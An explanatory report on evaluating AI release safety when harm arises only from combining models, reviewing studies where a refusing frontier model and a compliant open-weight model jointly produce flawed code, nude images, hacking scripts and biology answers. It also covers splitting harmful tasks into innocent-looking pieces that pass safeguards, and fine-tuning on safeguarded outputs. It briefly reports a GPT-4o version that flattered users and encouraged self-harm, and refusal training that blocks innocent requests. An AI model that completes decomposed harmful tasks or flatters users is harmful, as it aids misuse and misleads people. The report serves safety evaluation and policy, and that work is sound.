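# Judging whether an AI model is safe to release when harm arises only from combining models

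## What does it mean for harm to arise only from combining models?

Combined harm is harm that becomes feasible only when someone uses two or more separately released AI models or tools together. It complicates decisions about whether a model is safe to release, because companies and regulators mostly judge models one at a time. A company might test its new model, find that it gives little help to a would-be hacker or maker of biological weapons, and release it. The usual tests don't show whether the model would give real help when used with another company's model or with a program for designing proteins.

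### Releasing a model, and taking it back

The AI models discussed here are very large sets of numbers, called weights or parameters, which a developer sets by training on text and other data. The developer decides whether to release a model, meaning to make it available to outsiders, usually under a safety policy it wrote itself. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, counted twelve companies that published or updated such policies in 2025. Most of the policies rest on if-then commitments, under which the company will add stated safeguards or hold a model back if tests show that it has reached a stated level of dangerous ability. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, gives the example of Anthropic, which kept its Mythos model from the general public because of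 its hacking abilities. The European Union and California have added legal duties, largely to document and disclose risks, but the decision to release still starts with the developer.

Developers release models in two main ways. A hosted model stays on its provider's computers, and outsiders send it requests through an app or a programming interface. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and modify the weights. The difference matters most when something goes wrong. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. OpenAI cannot undo the release of gpt-oss-120b this way. That model is open-weight, and people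 were downloading it more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Websites that distribute models can take one down, which deters casual users, but anyone who already has a copy can keep using and sharing it.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to AI, lists what the provider of a hosted model can do after release: monitor use, limit its rate, close accounts, improve the safeguards, or shut the model off. Once someone downloads a model's weights, the developer can do none of this to that copy, and the person who has it can combine it with other models without the developer knowing. If a second model that makes the combination dangerous appears a year after release, the provider of a hosted model can still respond, although it cannot take back anything the model has already written.

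Some releases fall between the two. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Z.AI, which helped write the framework, released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. Z.AI first let vetted security partners try the model under controlled conditions, then widened access through an interface, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Releasing a model this way gives the developer time to find problems, but publishing the weights is still irreversible.

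### How developers test a single model

Zhang describes three kinds of test for dangerous abilities. The cheapest is an automated assessment, in which the model answers fixed questions or completes set tasks. For one such test, virologists with doctorates wrote 322 questions on laboratory troubleshooting. Automated tests are easy to repeat and compare, but they capture little of the back-and-forth of real misuse. In expert red-teaming, specialists act as attackers and try to get dangerous help from the model, so the result depends a good deal on who they are and how much time they have.

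The third kind, the human uplift trial, uses a design from medicine in which one group attempts a task with the model and a comparable group attempts it without. In a trial from March 2026, novices with access to AI models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity questions as novices with only ordinary internet search. The first group could use several companies' models, so the fourfold figure reflects access to the whole set rather than to any one model. An uplift trial can therefore be designed to measure the joint effect of several models.

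Developers then have to interpret the results, and many look at marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with everything else available. That requires a baseline, a list of the models, tools and information that testers assume people already have. Zhang notes that evaluators often find it hard to establish a shared baseline. Zhang also quotes the machine learning researcher David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that present tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. The same month, Anthropic said that even after extensive evaluation it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4.6, then its newest public model, could help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons of mass destruction. These difficulties arise even when testing one model, and combining models adds further ones.

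Besides testing models, developers train them to decline harmful requests. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, which is to train the model further on harmful questions paired with refusals. One side effect is that the model also learns to associate harmless features of those questions with refusal, so it refuses some innocent requests.

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) report in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, a paper from OpenAI, that the company's o3 model treated two questions about igniting a pyrotechnic charge differently, though both sought the same information. The model answered the one that read like a physics exercise and refused the blunter one. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed its training to focus on the answer rather than the user's apparent intent. Each answer receives a safety score and a helpfulness score,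 both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product, so a plainly unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is. This probably makes individual answers safer, as the paper's tests suggest. But the reward covers only one answer in one conversation, so it doesn't reflect what happens if a user gives a harmless answer to a different model.

Refusal training is even weaker in open-weight models because, as Tse and colleagues point out, a small number of harmful training examples can undo it.

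### Four kinds of combination

People combine models in several ways, nearly always for ordinary purposes. The simplest is to use two general-purpose models in turn. A novelist might get a plot outline from a model that plans well and paste it into another that writes better dialogue, so neither provider sees the whole job. Companies have begun to automate this. *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that looks to the user like a single model but uses a trained coordinator to distribute work among several models with different strengths.

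A general model can also direct a specialised tool, meaning a model or program built for one technical field. If a farmer asks whether to cut hay on Thursday, a general model can turn the question into inputs for a weather program, run the program, and turn the resulting numbers into advice. Neither could answer the farmer alone, because the weather program can't process the question and the general model has no forecast of its own. The general model's main contribution here is to let a person without training use a tool that used to require some.

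Merging goes further because it creates a new model by blending the weights of two or more published models into one set. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024) describes merging a Japanese language model with models trained for mathematics. Only the merged model correctly answered one mathematical question that required knowledge of Japan. An English mathematics model failed even when the question was translated into English. *Model Merging* (2026) found the same effect across languages. Its models, which combined a language model with a mathematics model, beat both of their sources by 10–20% in accuracy on translated school mathematics problems. Merging requires access to the weights, so outsiders can do it only with open-weight models. Even if the source models passed tests, the merged model is untested until someone chooses to test it.

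The last kind involves agents, which are models running inside software that lets them take actions step by step, such as searching, paying or sending messages. An agent may connect to many services run by different companies. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives the example of an agent booking a trip to Paris. The agent can compare prices only when it has the traveller's profile, a flight search and a hotel search. It can offer a discounted package only after it has a flight, a hotel and an insurance quote. Spera also examined 900 records of multi-step tasks from public benchmarks and found that about 43% contained at least one step that likewise required several things together. The tasks were ordinary, so the figure doesn't measure how often harm arises this way, but it does suggest that the structure is common.

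Different people are in a position to notice each of the four kinds. In the agent case, each service at least has a record of its own part, but a merger can happen on a private computer, where no provider has any record of it.

### Harms that add up and harms that need the combination

A harm can involve two models without being a combined harm. Suppose two models can each write convincing scam emails. A swindler who uses both may send more emails, which adds to the total damage, but either model alone would have been enough to run the scam.

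The distinction is easier to hold on to with some notation. Write R(A) for the risk from releasing model A alone, R(B) for the risk from releasing model B alone, and R(A,B) for the risk when both are available. The interaction term is what is left after subtracting the separate risks from the joint one:

I = R(A,B) − R(A) − R(B)

Suppose model A alone carries a risk R(A) of 2 and model B alone a risk R(B) of 3. The interaction term is the joint risk minus the sum of these two. If the joint risk is 5, the term is zero and the combination adds no risk of its own. If the joint risk is 12, the combination adds 7. If the models do much the same thing, the joint risk might be only 3, because a swindler with one of them gains little from the other, and the term is then -2. When harm arises only from combining the models, R(A) and R(B) are both zero, so the interaction term equals the joint risk.

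Spera gives a minimal version of that case, in which a forbidden outcome follows only when two abilities are both present. One system has the first ability and another has the second. Each passes any test for the forbidden outcome, however careful the tester is, because it cannot produce that outcome alone, but the two together can. Spera acknowledges that the underlying mathematics is not new, and people who work on computer security have long known about the problem. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, cite an older result by McCullough, who showed that connecting two individually secure systems can produce an insecure one. These results show that passing separate tests does not guarantee joint safety, but they do not show how often real models fail jointly. Answering that takes experiments, and Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024),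 in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, ran some of the first.

Combined harm is easily confused with risk that accumulates over repeated releases, but the two are different. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in marginal risk can add up to a large increase in overall risk, even if each one looked acceptable. A regulator could in principle deal with that by keeping a running total of the risk from each release. That total would not include a combined harm, since each model would be entered as zero.

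### What a single releaser cannot see

The main difficulty is that whoever decides whether to release a model has only one part of any harmful combination. The other parts may belong to competitors, a university laboratory or a hobbyist who has merged two models at home, and some may not exist yet. A developer could test its model with every tool available in March, but those tests would not cover a tool that appears in September. Jones and colleagues conclude that developers should keep testing combinations for as long as a model is in use, because any new release by anyone could create a new risk. This is demanding but possible for a hosted model, whereas the developer of an open-weight model may learn of the risk when it can no longer do anything about the copies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise warns that evaluations of individual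 systems might miss risks that arise when several AI systems and people interact, and adds that audits of whole systems are not yet common.

Looking harder for dangerous partners does not solve the problem either, because almost any capable model can contribute to some harm. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, give the example of phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to lure someone to a harmful web page or attachment. The email itself is ordinary, and the malicious content is in the page or attachment, which the model never receives, so the only way to stop a model from writing phishing emails is to stop it from writing emails. They allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. For most misuse, though, they think defences belong mainly outside the model, for example in email scanners. They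 also see some promise in providers reviewing an account's past requests, although a provider sees only the requests sent to its own model.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a model's potential to form part of a harmful combination cannot be enough to block its release, since nearly every useful model has that potential. A workable rule would have to single out models whose contribution to the harm is large or hard to replace, or that are likely to be combined with the other models needed to cause it, and people would have to apply it with incomplete information.

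### An older form of the question

Long before AI, governments faced a similar problem in deciding what to keep secret, because they release information piece by piece, often to people who ask for a single document, and cannot recall it afterwards. The mosaic theory is the legal argument that items that are harmless or unprotected individually can matter when someone combines them. Under United States secrecy rules, officials may classify a compilation, which is a collection of individually unclassified items, as a whole under stated conditions. But the official who decides on one document may not know what a foreign intelligence service already holds or what another agency will publish next year. And almost any fact about a government's work could be useful to somebody, so officials who withheld everything that might be harmful in combination with other information would release very little.

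## What evidence shows that models judged safe alone can do harm together?

Since 2024, researchers have shown several times that two models together can produce harmful output that neither produces alone. Most of these tests pair general-purpose models and score their answers to set questions. Fewer tests cover general-purpose models that direct biological tools, and in those it is hard to tell how much of the result comes from the combination. Real misuse is even harder to study, because a company sees only the requests that people send to its own models.

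### The first experiments

Jones and colleagues circulated their study in 2024 and published it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. It starts from a threat model, a description of what an attacker wants and has available. The attacker has a set of models and wants one harmful output, such as a working hacking script. At each step the attacker, who can use everything from earlier steps, picks a model, sends it a request and reads the answer. The attacker succeeds if an answer meets the goal within a fixed number of steps. If the set contains only one model, this is the situation developers already test.

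The attacker in this setup can't be too skilled, because someone who could write the hacking script unaided would succeed with any set of models, and the experiment wouldn't measure what the models contribute. Jones and colleagues therefore consider attackers who need to automate the work, and so have to fix one strategy in advance, and attackers who want something no human could produce. Their experiments mainly cover the first kind.

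Most of the experiments paired a capable model that nearly always refused harmful requests with a weaker open-weight model that usually complied but often did the task badly. The capable model was a version of Anthropic's Claude 3 or, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 3. It did the difficult but harmless parts of the task, and the weaker model did the easy but harmful parts.

Jones and colleagues compared each pair of models with two single-model baselines. In the first, one model received the whole harmful request at once. In the second, one model did all the parts itself, with the task divided the same way as for the pair. Dividing a task can help even without another model, so the second baseline is needed to tell whether combining models adds anything beyond the division.

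### Results for code, images, scripts and persuasion

The largest experiment tested whether models could write a program that did a specified job but contained a deliberate security flaw. It used 300 cases, made from 100 programming tasks with three possible flaws each. In the best-known result, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, succeeded together in 43% of cases, whereas Opus alone never succeeded and Llama alone succeeded in about 3% at most.

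Other pairs gave less clear results. Opus and Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, had the highest success rate, 50%, but Mistral 7B alone succeeded in 24% of cases, so it was hardly safe by itself. Adding Opus to Mixtral 8x7B, a larger model from the same company, raised the success rate only from 25% to 31%. Mixtral did no better with Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest Claude 3 model, than alone. Llama 2 13B reached just 4% with Opus, largely because it still refused about 84% of the time. Refusal training in the weaker model can evidently give some protection too, unless someone removes it.

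The table gives the main results. Each figure is the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Task and models | Weaker model, one request | Weaker model doing all parts | Stronger model, one request | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed code: Llama 2 70B and Claude 3 Opus | 2.0% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 42.7% |
| Flawed code: Mistral 7B and Claude 3 Opus | 24.3% | 17.0% | 0.0% | 49.7% |
| Nude images, everyday activities: Stable Diffusion 1.5 and DALL-E 3 | 1.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 14.0% |
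| Nude images, unrealistic settings: same models | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 30.0% |
| Nude images, yoga: same models | 0.0% | 12.0% | 1.0% | 54.0% |
| Hacking scripts: Mixtral 8x7B and Claude 3 Opus | 10.8% | 8.5% | 1.5% | 21.5% |
| Persuasion, one simulated user: Mistral 7B and Claude 3 Opus | 47.3% | 68.0% | 0.0% | 71.7% |
| Persuasion, two simulated users: same models | 17.7% | 25.3% | 0.0% | 33.7% |

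The image results are useful because they don't depend on an AI judge. Jones and colleagues labelled the images themselves, in shuffled order and without knowing which models had made them. Used alone, Stable Diffusion, the open-weight image model, made unrealistic pictures, and DALL-E 3 refused. The two models together did much better in all three sets of 100 prompts.

The numbers for hacking scripts are small. With 130 tasks, the rise from 10.8% to 21.5% means 28 successful scripts instead of 14. Claude 3 Haiku refused only about half of these requests when it handled them in parts, so it could act as the weaker partner. It succeeded 13% of the time when paired with Opus and 11% when it did every part itself, a difference too small to mean much.

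The persuasion experiment gives the weakest evidence. The models wrote tweets meant to make particular Twitter users think worse of a politician. OpenAI's GPT-4 predicted the users' reactions from the tweet histories of accounts linked to a Russian disinformation operation, and no real users took part. For a single user, dividing the work without Opus raised Mistral 7B's score from 47% to 68%. Adding Opus raised it to 72%, a gain within the margin of error. Opus made a clearer difference when the same tweets had to persuade two users at once.

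In a plain-language summary, Jones and colleagues write that combinations sometimes outperform individual models by a factor of ten. The best-known pair does, but the other language-model results in the table typically show a doubling or less.

The study has other limits. Claude 3 Opus wrote the programming and hacking tasks, and GPT-4 graded everything except the images. A "success" in the code experiments therefore means that GPT-4 judged that the code would work, not that anyone used it to break into a computer. Jones and colleagues argue that a poor grader would misjudge single models and pairs alike, and that a jump from 3% to 43% is too large to be an artefact. Their argument seems reasonable for the largest gaps, but less so for the small ones. The models tested are from 2024 or earlier, and today's are far more capable.

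The study also does not show that combining models is an attacker's best option. The usual alternative is a jailbreak, which tricks a model into answering a request it would normally refuse. Jones and colleagues tried jailbreaks only lightly, and they accept that better ones might have worked more often on some of their tasks.

### Newer models and other routes to misuse

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, made the comparison with jailbreaks and, in a later revision, added GPT-5. They noted that most misuse tests are too easy. If a weak model with no safeguards can answer the questions, the test can't show whether a strong model adds anything. They generated 4,800 candidate questions and kept 50 on biology that safety-trained models refused, that weak models usually got wrong, and that several strong models willing to respond answered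 the same way. They used this agreement in place of checking the answers, so some of the answers counted as correct could be wrong.

When asked directly, GPT-5 answered only 1.3% of the questions correctly, because it refused nearly all of them. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, could do little better than guess. The two models together reached 45% with a method like that of Jones and colleagues and 51% with an improved version. The jump from 1.3% is a little misleading because the questions were multiple choice and Brown and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers, so GPT-5 scored below random guessing. Qwen's score is a fairer baseline, and the gain over it is smaller but still large.

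The comparison with jailbreaks depended heavily on the model:

| Stronger model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Best combination with Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

An attacker hardly needed a second model to misuse Gemini 2.5 Pro, since the plain request worked about two times in three. GPT-5 was the hardest of these models to jailbreak, and combining models was by far the most successful method against it. This suggests that as developers get better at making a model refuse, combining it with another one becomes a relatively more attractive way to misuse it. Combining seems to work because the partial requests look innocent. GPT-5 answered 48% of them, and a standard safety classifier did only slightly better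 than chance at telling them apart from harmless requests.

However, an attacker may not need a second model. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) tested agents on harmful tasks, first whole and then split into smaller tasks that each looked harmless. Six agents succeeded at most 2.8% of the time with the whole task, and between 43% and 68% of the time with the pieces. A single agent did all the pieces, so the harm didn't come from combining models. The ordinary test, which used the whole task, missed an ability that a developer could have found without knowing anything about other companies' models.

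*Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026) got the opposite result in conversations about cybersecurity. Eight models complied less often when a request came in stages (57% of cases) than when it came all at once (74%), although two of the eight complied more often when it came in stages. Of the replies that changed from compliance to refusal, 54% referred to something earlier in the conversation, compared with 5% of those that stayed compliant. The models probably refused more because they could see the earlier stages. Two models from different companies don't share a conversation, so a combination would lack this protection, although the paper did not test combinations.

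### Using one model to train another

In the experiments above, the attacker needs both models at the time of the attack. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) tested a more lasting combination in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*. They trained an open-weight model, whose refusals had already been removed, on harmless answers from a safeguarded frontier model, then scored the open-weight model on eight tasks about chemical weapons.

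They measured how much of the distance to the frontier model the training covered. Let W be the open-weight model's score before training, F its score afterwards, and S the score of the frontier model with its safeguards bypassed. The share of the gap recovered is

(F − W) / (S − W)

If the open-weight model scores 2 before training and 4 after, and the frontier model scores 7, training has closed 2/5, or 40%, of the gap between them. The actual figure was about 39% for Llama 3.3 70B trained on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 25% for the smallest open-weight model. Training on chemistry textbooks or on the open-weight models' own answers gave little improvement or made performance worse, so the frontier model seems to have supplied something these other sources did not.

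Safeguards still made a difference. In one comparison, training on a frontier model's harmless answers recovered 34% of the gap, while training on its harmful answers recovered 51%. But harmless answers from a newer model, Claude 4 Opus, recovered 71% measured against the same older standard, more than the older model's harmful answers did.

These percentages are based on another AI model's ratings of the quality of written instructions. That model agreed with human chemical weapons experts on 88% of the comparisons they made, but it caught only about half of the mistakes that Kaunismaa and colleagues planted, and in chemistry one mistake can ruin a whole procedure. Recovering 39% of the gap therefore doesn't mean that a person would get 39% of the way to a weapon.

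Even so, this kind of combination is particularly hard to reverse. Once the training ends, the attacker no longer needs the hosted model, so its provider can't undo the harm by closing the account. The provider would also have seen only harmless questions and answers.

### General models and biological tools

Many worries about combined harm concern biology, where general models can operate specialised tools. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. Pairing each tool with 15 general models would give more than 16,000 combinations, not counting those that use two tools at once.

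The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, a 2026 brief from an industry body for leading AI developers, describes two ways that combining a general model with biological tools could increase risk. The model could let people without training use existing tools, and it could help experts design something more dangerous than they could otherwise. The brief also warns that the combination may have abilities that are not apparent when testers examine either part alone. Most of this is conjecture, but researchers have begun to test parts of it.

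The tests so far give more support to the first worry. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, a report from the RAND research institute, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found that agents built on seven language models could choose biological tools and begin operating them. They recommended further tests of whether agents can also use the tools for design. In *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026) tested 15 frontier models on using protein design tools. Seven refused every task, and the others varied widely. Cai and colleagues concluded that current models can substantially lower the barriers to protein design, but found them inconsistent at planning and at combining biological knowledge with the tools.

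Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DRYLAB-Bench*, came closer to measuring the effect of the combination. They gave 15 frontier models 30 tasks, each aimed at altering a protein in a dangerous way. They did not make the altered proteins, but compared the models' proposals with laboratory measurements that other researchers had published for nearly 188,000 single changes to proteins. A score of 0 means a proposal was no more dangerous than the average measured change, and a score of 1 means it was one standard deviation above average.

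The models' average score was 0.359 without tools and 0.475 after up to four rounds of revision with six biological tools available. The share of proposals that fell in the most dangerous tenth of measured changes rose from 21.4% to 23.5%, where random choice would give 10%. The tools seem to help, but the general models reached roughly three quarters of the final score without them, so by the standard of combined harm they were already a concern alone.

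The tools may not account for all of the remaining quarter, because the models also had more attempts to improve their proposals, which might have helped even without tools. Wang and colleagues ran a comparison to check this, but the results were too noisy to tell. They also didn't test a person using the tools without a general model. The interaction term requires a separate figure for each part, so it can't be calculated from this study.

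Models that did worse without tools tended to gain more from them, while Claude Opus 5, which did slightly better than average without them, gained almost nothing. Claude Fable 5 had the largest gain, but it refused 87 of its 90 attempts, so that figure is based on very few answers. Five models, including GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3, refused nothing in the main test.

Unlike these studies, the novice uplift trial mentioned earlier involved ordinary people. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave the novices models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic because a real attacker could use several and check one against another. But no group had only one model, so the trial can't show how much having several helped. Individual models answering without a human often did better than the novices with several models, which suggests that having several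 may not have helped much.

### Published parts that are harmless alone

Developers of open-weight models also publish add-ons that other people can attach to a model to change its behavior. An add-on has no harmful abilities of its own, and may even be meant to make models safer. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) presents one that strengthens refusals in open-weight models after someone has modified them. It warns that people could misapply the add-on to weaken refusals instead, and recommends releasing such files in stages after a review. A harmless part could plausibly become dangerous in combination this way, but the paper does not test the misuse.

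### What is known about real attackers

Brown and colleagues describe two cases in which people used AI in a real crime or fraud. In January 2025 a man blew up a vehicle outside a hotel in Las Vegas. According to press reports, he had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition, and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. In the other case, people applied for remote jobs under false identities and used language models at each stage of recruitment, such as writing cover letters and answering interview questions.

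Both cases show people misusing models through a series of requests that each look fairly ordinary, which supports the idea that harm can be spread over many requests. Neither is an example of combined harm, because neither shows anyone combining models from different companies. The Las Vegas requests went to ChatGPT, and the account of the job fraud concerns what one provider could find by comparing many users' requests.

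Attackers may still be combining models without any one company's records showing it. If someone gets a harmless program from one company's model and alters it with an open-weight model at home, the company's records contain only the harmless program. An investigator would normally need the attacker's computer, or records from several companies, to discover that the attacker had combined models.

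### Does the risk grow as both models improve?

Jones and colleagues predicted that combining models would become more dangerous as both the stronger and the weaker model improved. None of these experiments tested this directly by giving the same tasks to pairs of models from different years. The available indirect evidence only partly supports the prediction.

Better frontier models seem to make combinations more effective. Kaunismaa and colleagues kept the open-weight model the same and found that it learned more from each newer frontier model in the OpenAI and Anthropic families. The effect was weaker in the original experiments. Four of the five open-weight models produced flawed code most often when paired with Opus, but Llama 2 70B did so nearly as often with the much smaller Haiku (39%, compared with 43% with Opus).

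When the weaker model improves, the pair usually succeeds more often, but the weaker model also succeeds more often by itself, so combining them may add less. For example, combining models raised Mixtral's success rate only from 25% to 31%. The gain doesn't always shrink, however. Brown and colleagues found similar gains when they replaced Qwen2.5-7B with other leading open-weight models.

How much a frontier model can add also depends on how far ahead of open-weight models it is. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI, put the average lag at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. A four-month lag is still a meaningful difference in ability, which Epoch AI compared to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

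Those figures are for general ability, and the lag can differ in dangerous fields. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of four to seven months for recent models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In biology, the gap may have been very small for some time. Zhang reports that when OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b before its release in August 2025, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on questions about practical laboratory problems.

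Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the frontier depend on which tests are used. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open-weight models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. One possible reason is that developers can prepare their models for tests whose questions are public. If so, estimates from public tests understate how far behind open-weight models are.

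Even the longer estimates are under a year, so an attacker's need for a frontier model is often temporary. Suppose a harmful task is too hard for today's open-weight models, but a frontier model can do the difficult part. For some months an attacker needs both. After that, an open-weight model may be able to do the whole task, possibly without refusing any of it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a test by the non-profit SaferAI in which the open-weight GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky cybersecurity and biology tasks it received.

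A single open-weight model may already be enough for some kinds of hacking. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 alone had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users. It did so for six Firefox releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

Each new frontier model can do some harder tasks that open-weight models can't yet do, so a gap remains even as open-weight models catch up on older tasks. Combined harm is therefore most likely in the months after a frontier model comes out, on the tasks where that model is furthest ahead.

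## How can the joint risk of several releases be measured or bounded?

Measuring combined harm means scoring whole sets of models instead of one model at a time. Write S for the set of models available at some time, and R(S) for the expected harm when that set is available. Expected harm is the damage each possible misuse would do, multiplied by its probability and added up. If a developer releases a new model m, its marginal risk is the difference it makes:

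marginal risk of m = R(S with m) − R(S)

Nobody has measured R for a real set of models, and any estimate would be rough. An invented example with two models can still show what we could settle with such numbers.

### Two models and a limit of 5

Suppose the risk R is 0 when neither model A nor model B is available, 1 when only one of them is, and 10 when both are. A regulator approves any release with a risk of 5 or less. If it tests each model alone, both score 1 and pass, and the total risk becomes 10. If it uses marginal risk instead, the first model released adds 1 and passes, but the second adds 10 − 1 = 9 and fails.

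Numbers like these can come from ordinary probabilities when an attack has two steps. If an unaided attacker succeeds at each step 10% of the time, the whole attack works 1% of the time. Suppose model A raises the chance of success at the first step to 90%, and model B does the same for the second. With either model alone, the attack works 9% of the time, 8 percentage points more than without help. With both, it works 81% of the time, 80 points more than without help. The pair therefore adds ten times as much risk as either model alone, as in the earlier example.

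*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how analysts can estimate such odds. They divide a scenario into parts and estimate each part as it would be without language models, relying heavily on how often similar events have happened. They can then work out how much risk using language models adds. An expert in the field reviews every scenario. The same approach could in principle compare one model with two, although each extra model requires more guesses about things that have never happened.

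The interaction term in the example is 10 − 1 − 1 = 8. Another useful number is the Shapley value, which is used in game theory to divide a joint result among its contributors. A model's Shapley value is the average of what it adds across every possible order of release. A adds 1 if it is released first and 9 if it is released second, so its Shapley value is 5. B's is also 5.

| Way of scoring | Model A | Model B | Result with a limit of 5 |
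|---|---|---|---|
| Each tested alone | 1 | 1 | Both pass |
| Marginal risk, A released first | 1 | 9 | B fails |
| Marginal risk, B released first | 9 | 1 | A fails |
| Shapley value | 5 | 5 | Both just pass |

These numbers suit different decisions. A high score for a model tested alone is normally reason enough to hold it back, but a low score doesn't measure the harm the model could do when combined with others. Marginal risk is the right number for deciding whether to release a model now, because it measures what the decision will change. Once A is out, holding back B prevents 9 units of harm. But using marginal risk puts the whole burden on whoever comes second, even if B's developer was more careful and finished only a month later. It also gives developers a reason to hurry.

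The interaction term measures how much the separate tests missed, in this case 8 of the 10 units. A regulator could use it to decide which pairs need joint tests or extra safeguards, but not which model in a pair to hold back, because the term describes the pair as a whole. With three models, each pair has its own term, and there may be another for all three together.

The Shapley values always add up to the total, so they are suitable for sharing out costs, such as compensation or the price of a monitoring scheme. They are a poor guide to whether a model is safe to release, because both models in the example meet the limit of 5 while the total is 10. A model's share also depends on what other people release. Suppose a third developer releases C, a near-copy of B that is just as dangerous with A but adds nothing to B. The total stays at 10, but A's share rises from 5 to about 6.3 and B's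 falls to about 1.8, although neither model has changed.

Marginal risk can be especially misleading about responsibility. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives the example of a worker who spends a career at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator can argue that its precautions would have made no difference, so its marginal contribution is zero. Courts in some places would still hold all five liable. The Shapley value assigns each mine a fifth of the harm, which is closer to those courts' view.

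### Comparing models one at a time

Developers who want to know a model's marginal risk often compare its test scores with those of the best models already available. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), the company gave the comparison with existing technology more weight than in earlier releases because it could do little about an open-weight model after release. It compared gpt-oss with closed models and with open-weight ones, including DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI tested these three without the deliberately harmful training it had given gpt-oss. That probably made gpt-oss look riskier by comparison, so the test was strict in this respect.

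However, comparing models one at a time can miss the risk they create together. If A is already out, a tester who scores A and B at 1 each will conclude that B adds nothing, when its real marginal risk is 9. The mistake is easy to make because "relative to what is already available" can mean "compared with each existing model" or "when added to all of them", and only the second meaning covers combined harm. Jones and colleagues point out that even a perfectly aligned model that never produces anything harmful could therefore have a large marginal risk.

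An uplift trial could measure the difference directly by giving one group everything in S and the other everything in S plus the new model. To measure the interaction term for A and B, the trial would need four groups, given neither model, only A, only B, or both. Human trials are already the most expensive kind of test, and extra groups add to the cost, so for most releases a developer would probably have to settle for automated versions.

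### How marginal risk became the standard measure

The term entered AI policy during a debate about open-weight models. Several studies had reported that these models could help people make biological weapons, write propaganda or run scams. In *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) responded that the critical question was how much risk such models added beyond that of closed models or older technologies such as search engines. They found little rigorous evidence either way. Some of the biological information described as dangerous in the studies was also on Wikipedia.

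*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) developed the question into a six-step procedure. An analyst names the threat, describes the existing risk, describes the existing defences, presents evidence of added risk, considers how easily people could defend against it, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. The paper applied this procedure to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. The step on defending against added risk also matters for joint risk, because defenders get access to new models too. They could use one to find and fix software flaws, for example, so a release can lower R as well as raise it.

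In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a United States government agency, adopted the idea in a report on open-weight models. Under its definition, a risk counts as marginal only if it is greater with open weights than without, greater for powerful general-purpose models than for other technology, and greater for future models than for open-weight models already released.

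This definition can leave out combined harm. Suppose B is as useful to someone with A whether B is hosted or open-weight. The 9 units B adds are then the same either way, so they don't count as marginal. That makes sense for NTIA's question, which was whether to regulate open-weight models more strictly than hosted ones, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to release B at all. NTIA also warned that the existence of other unsafe models doesn't make it wise to distribute another one.

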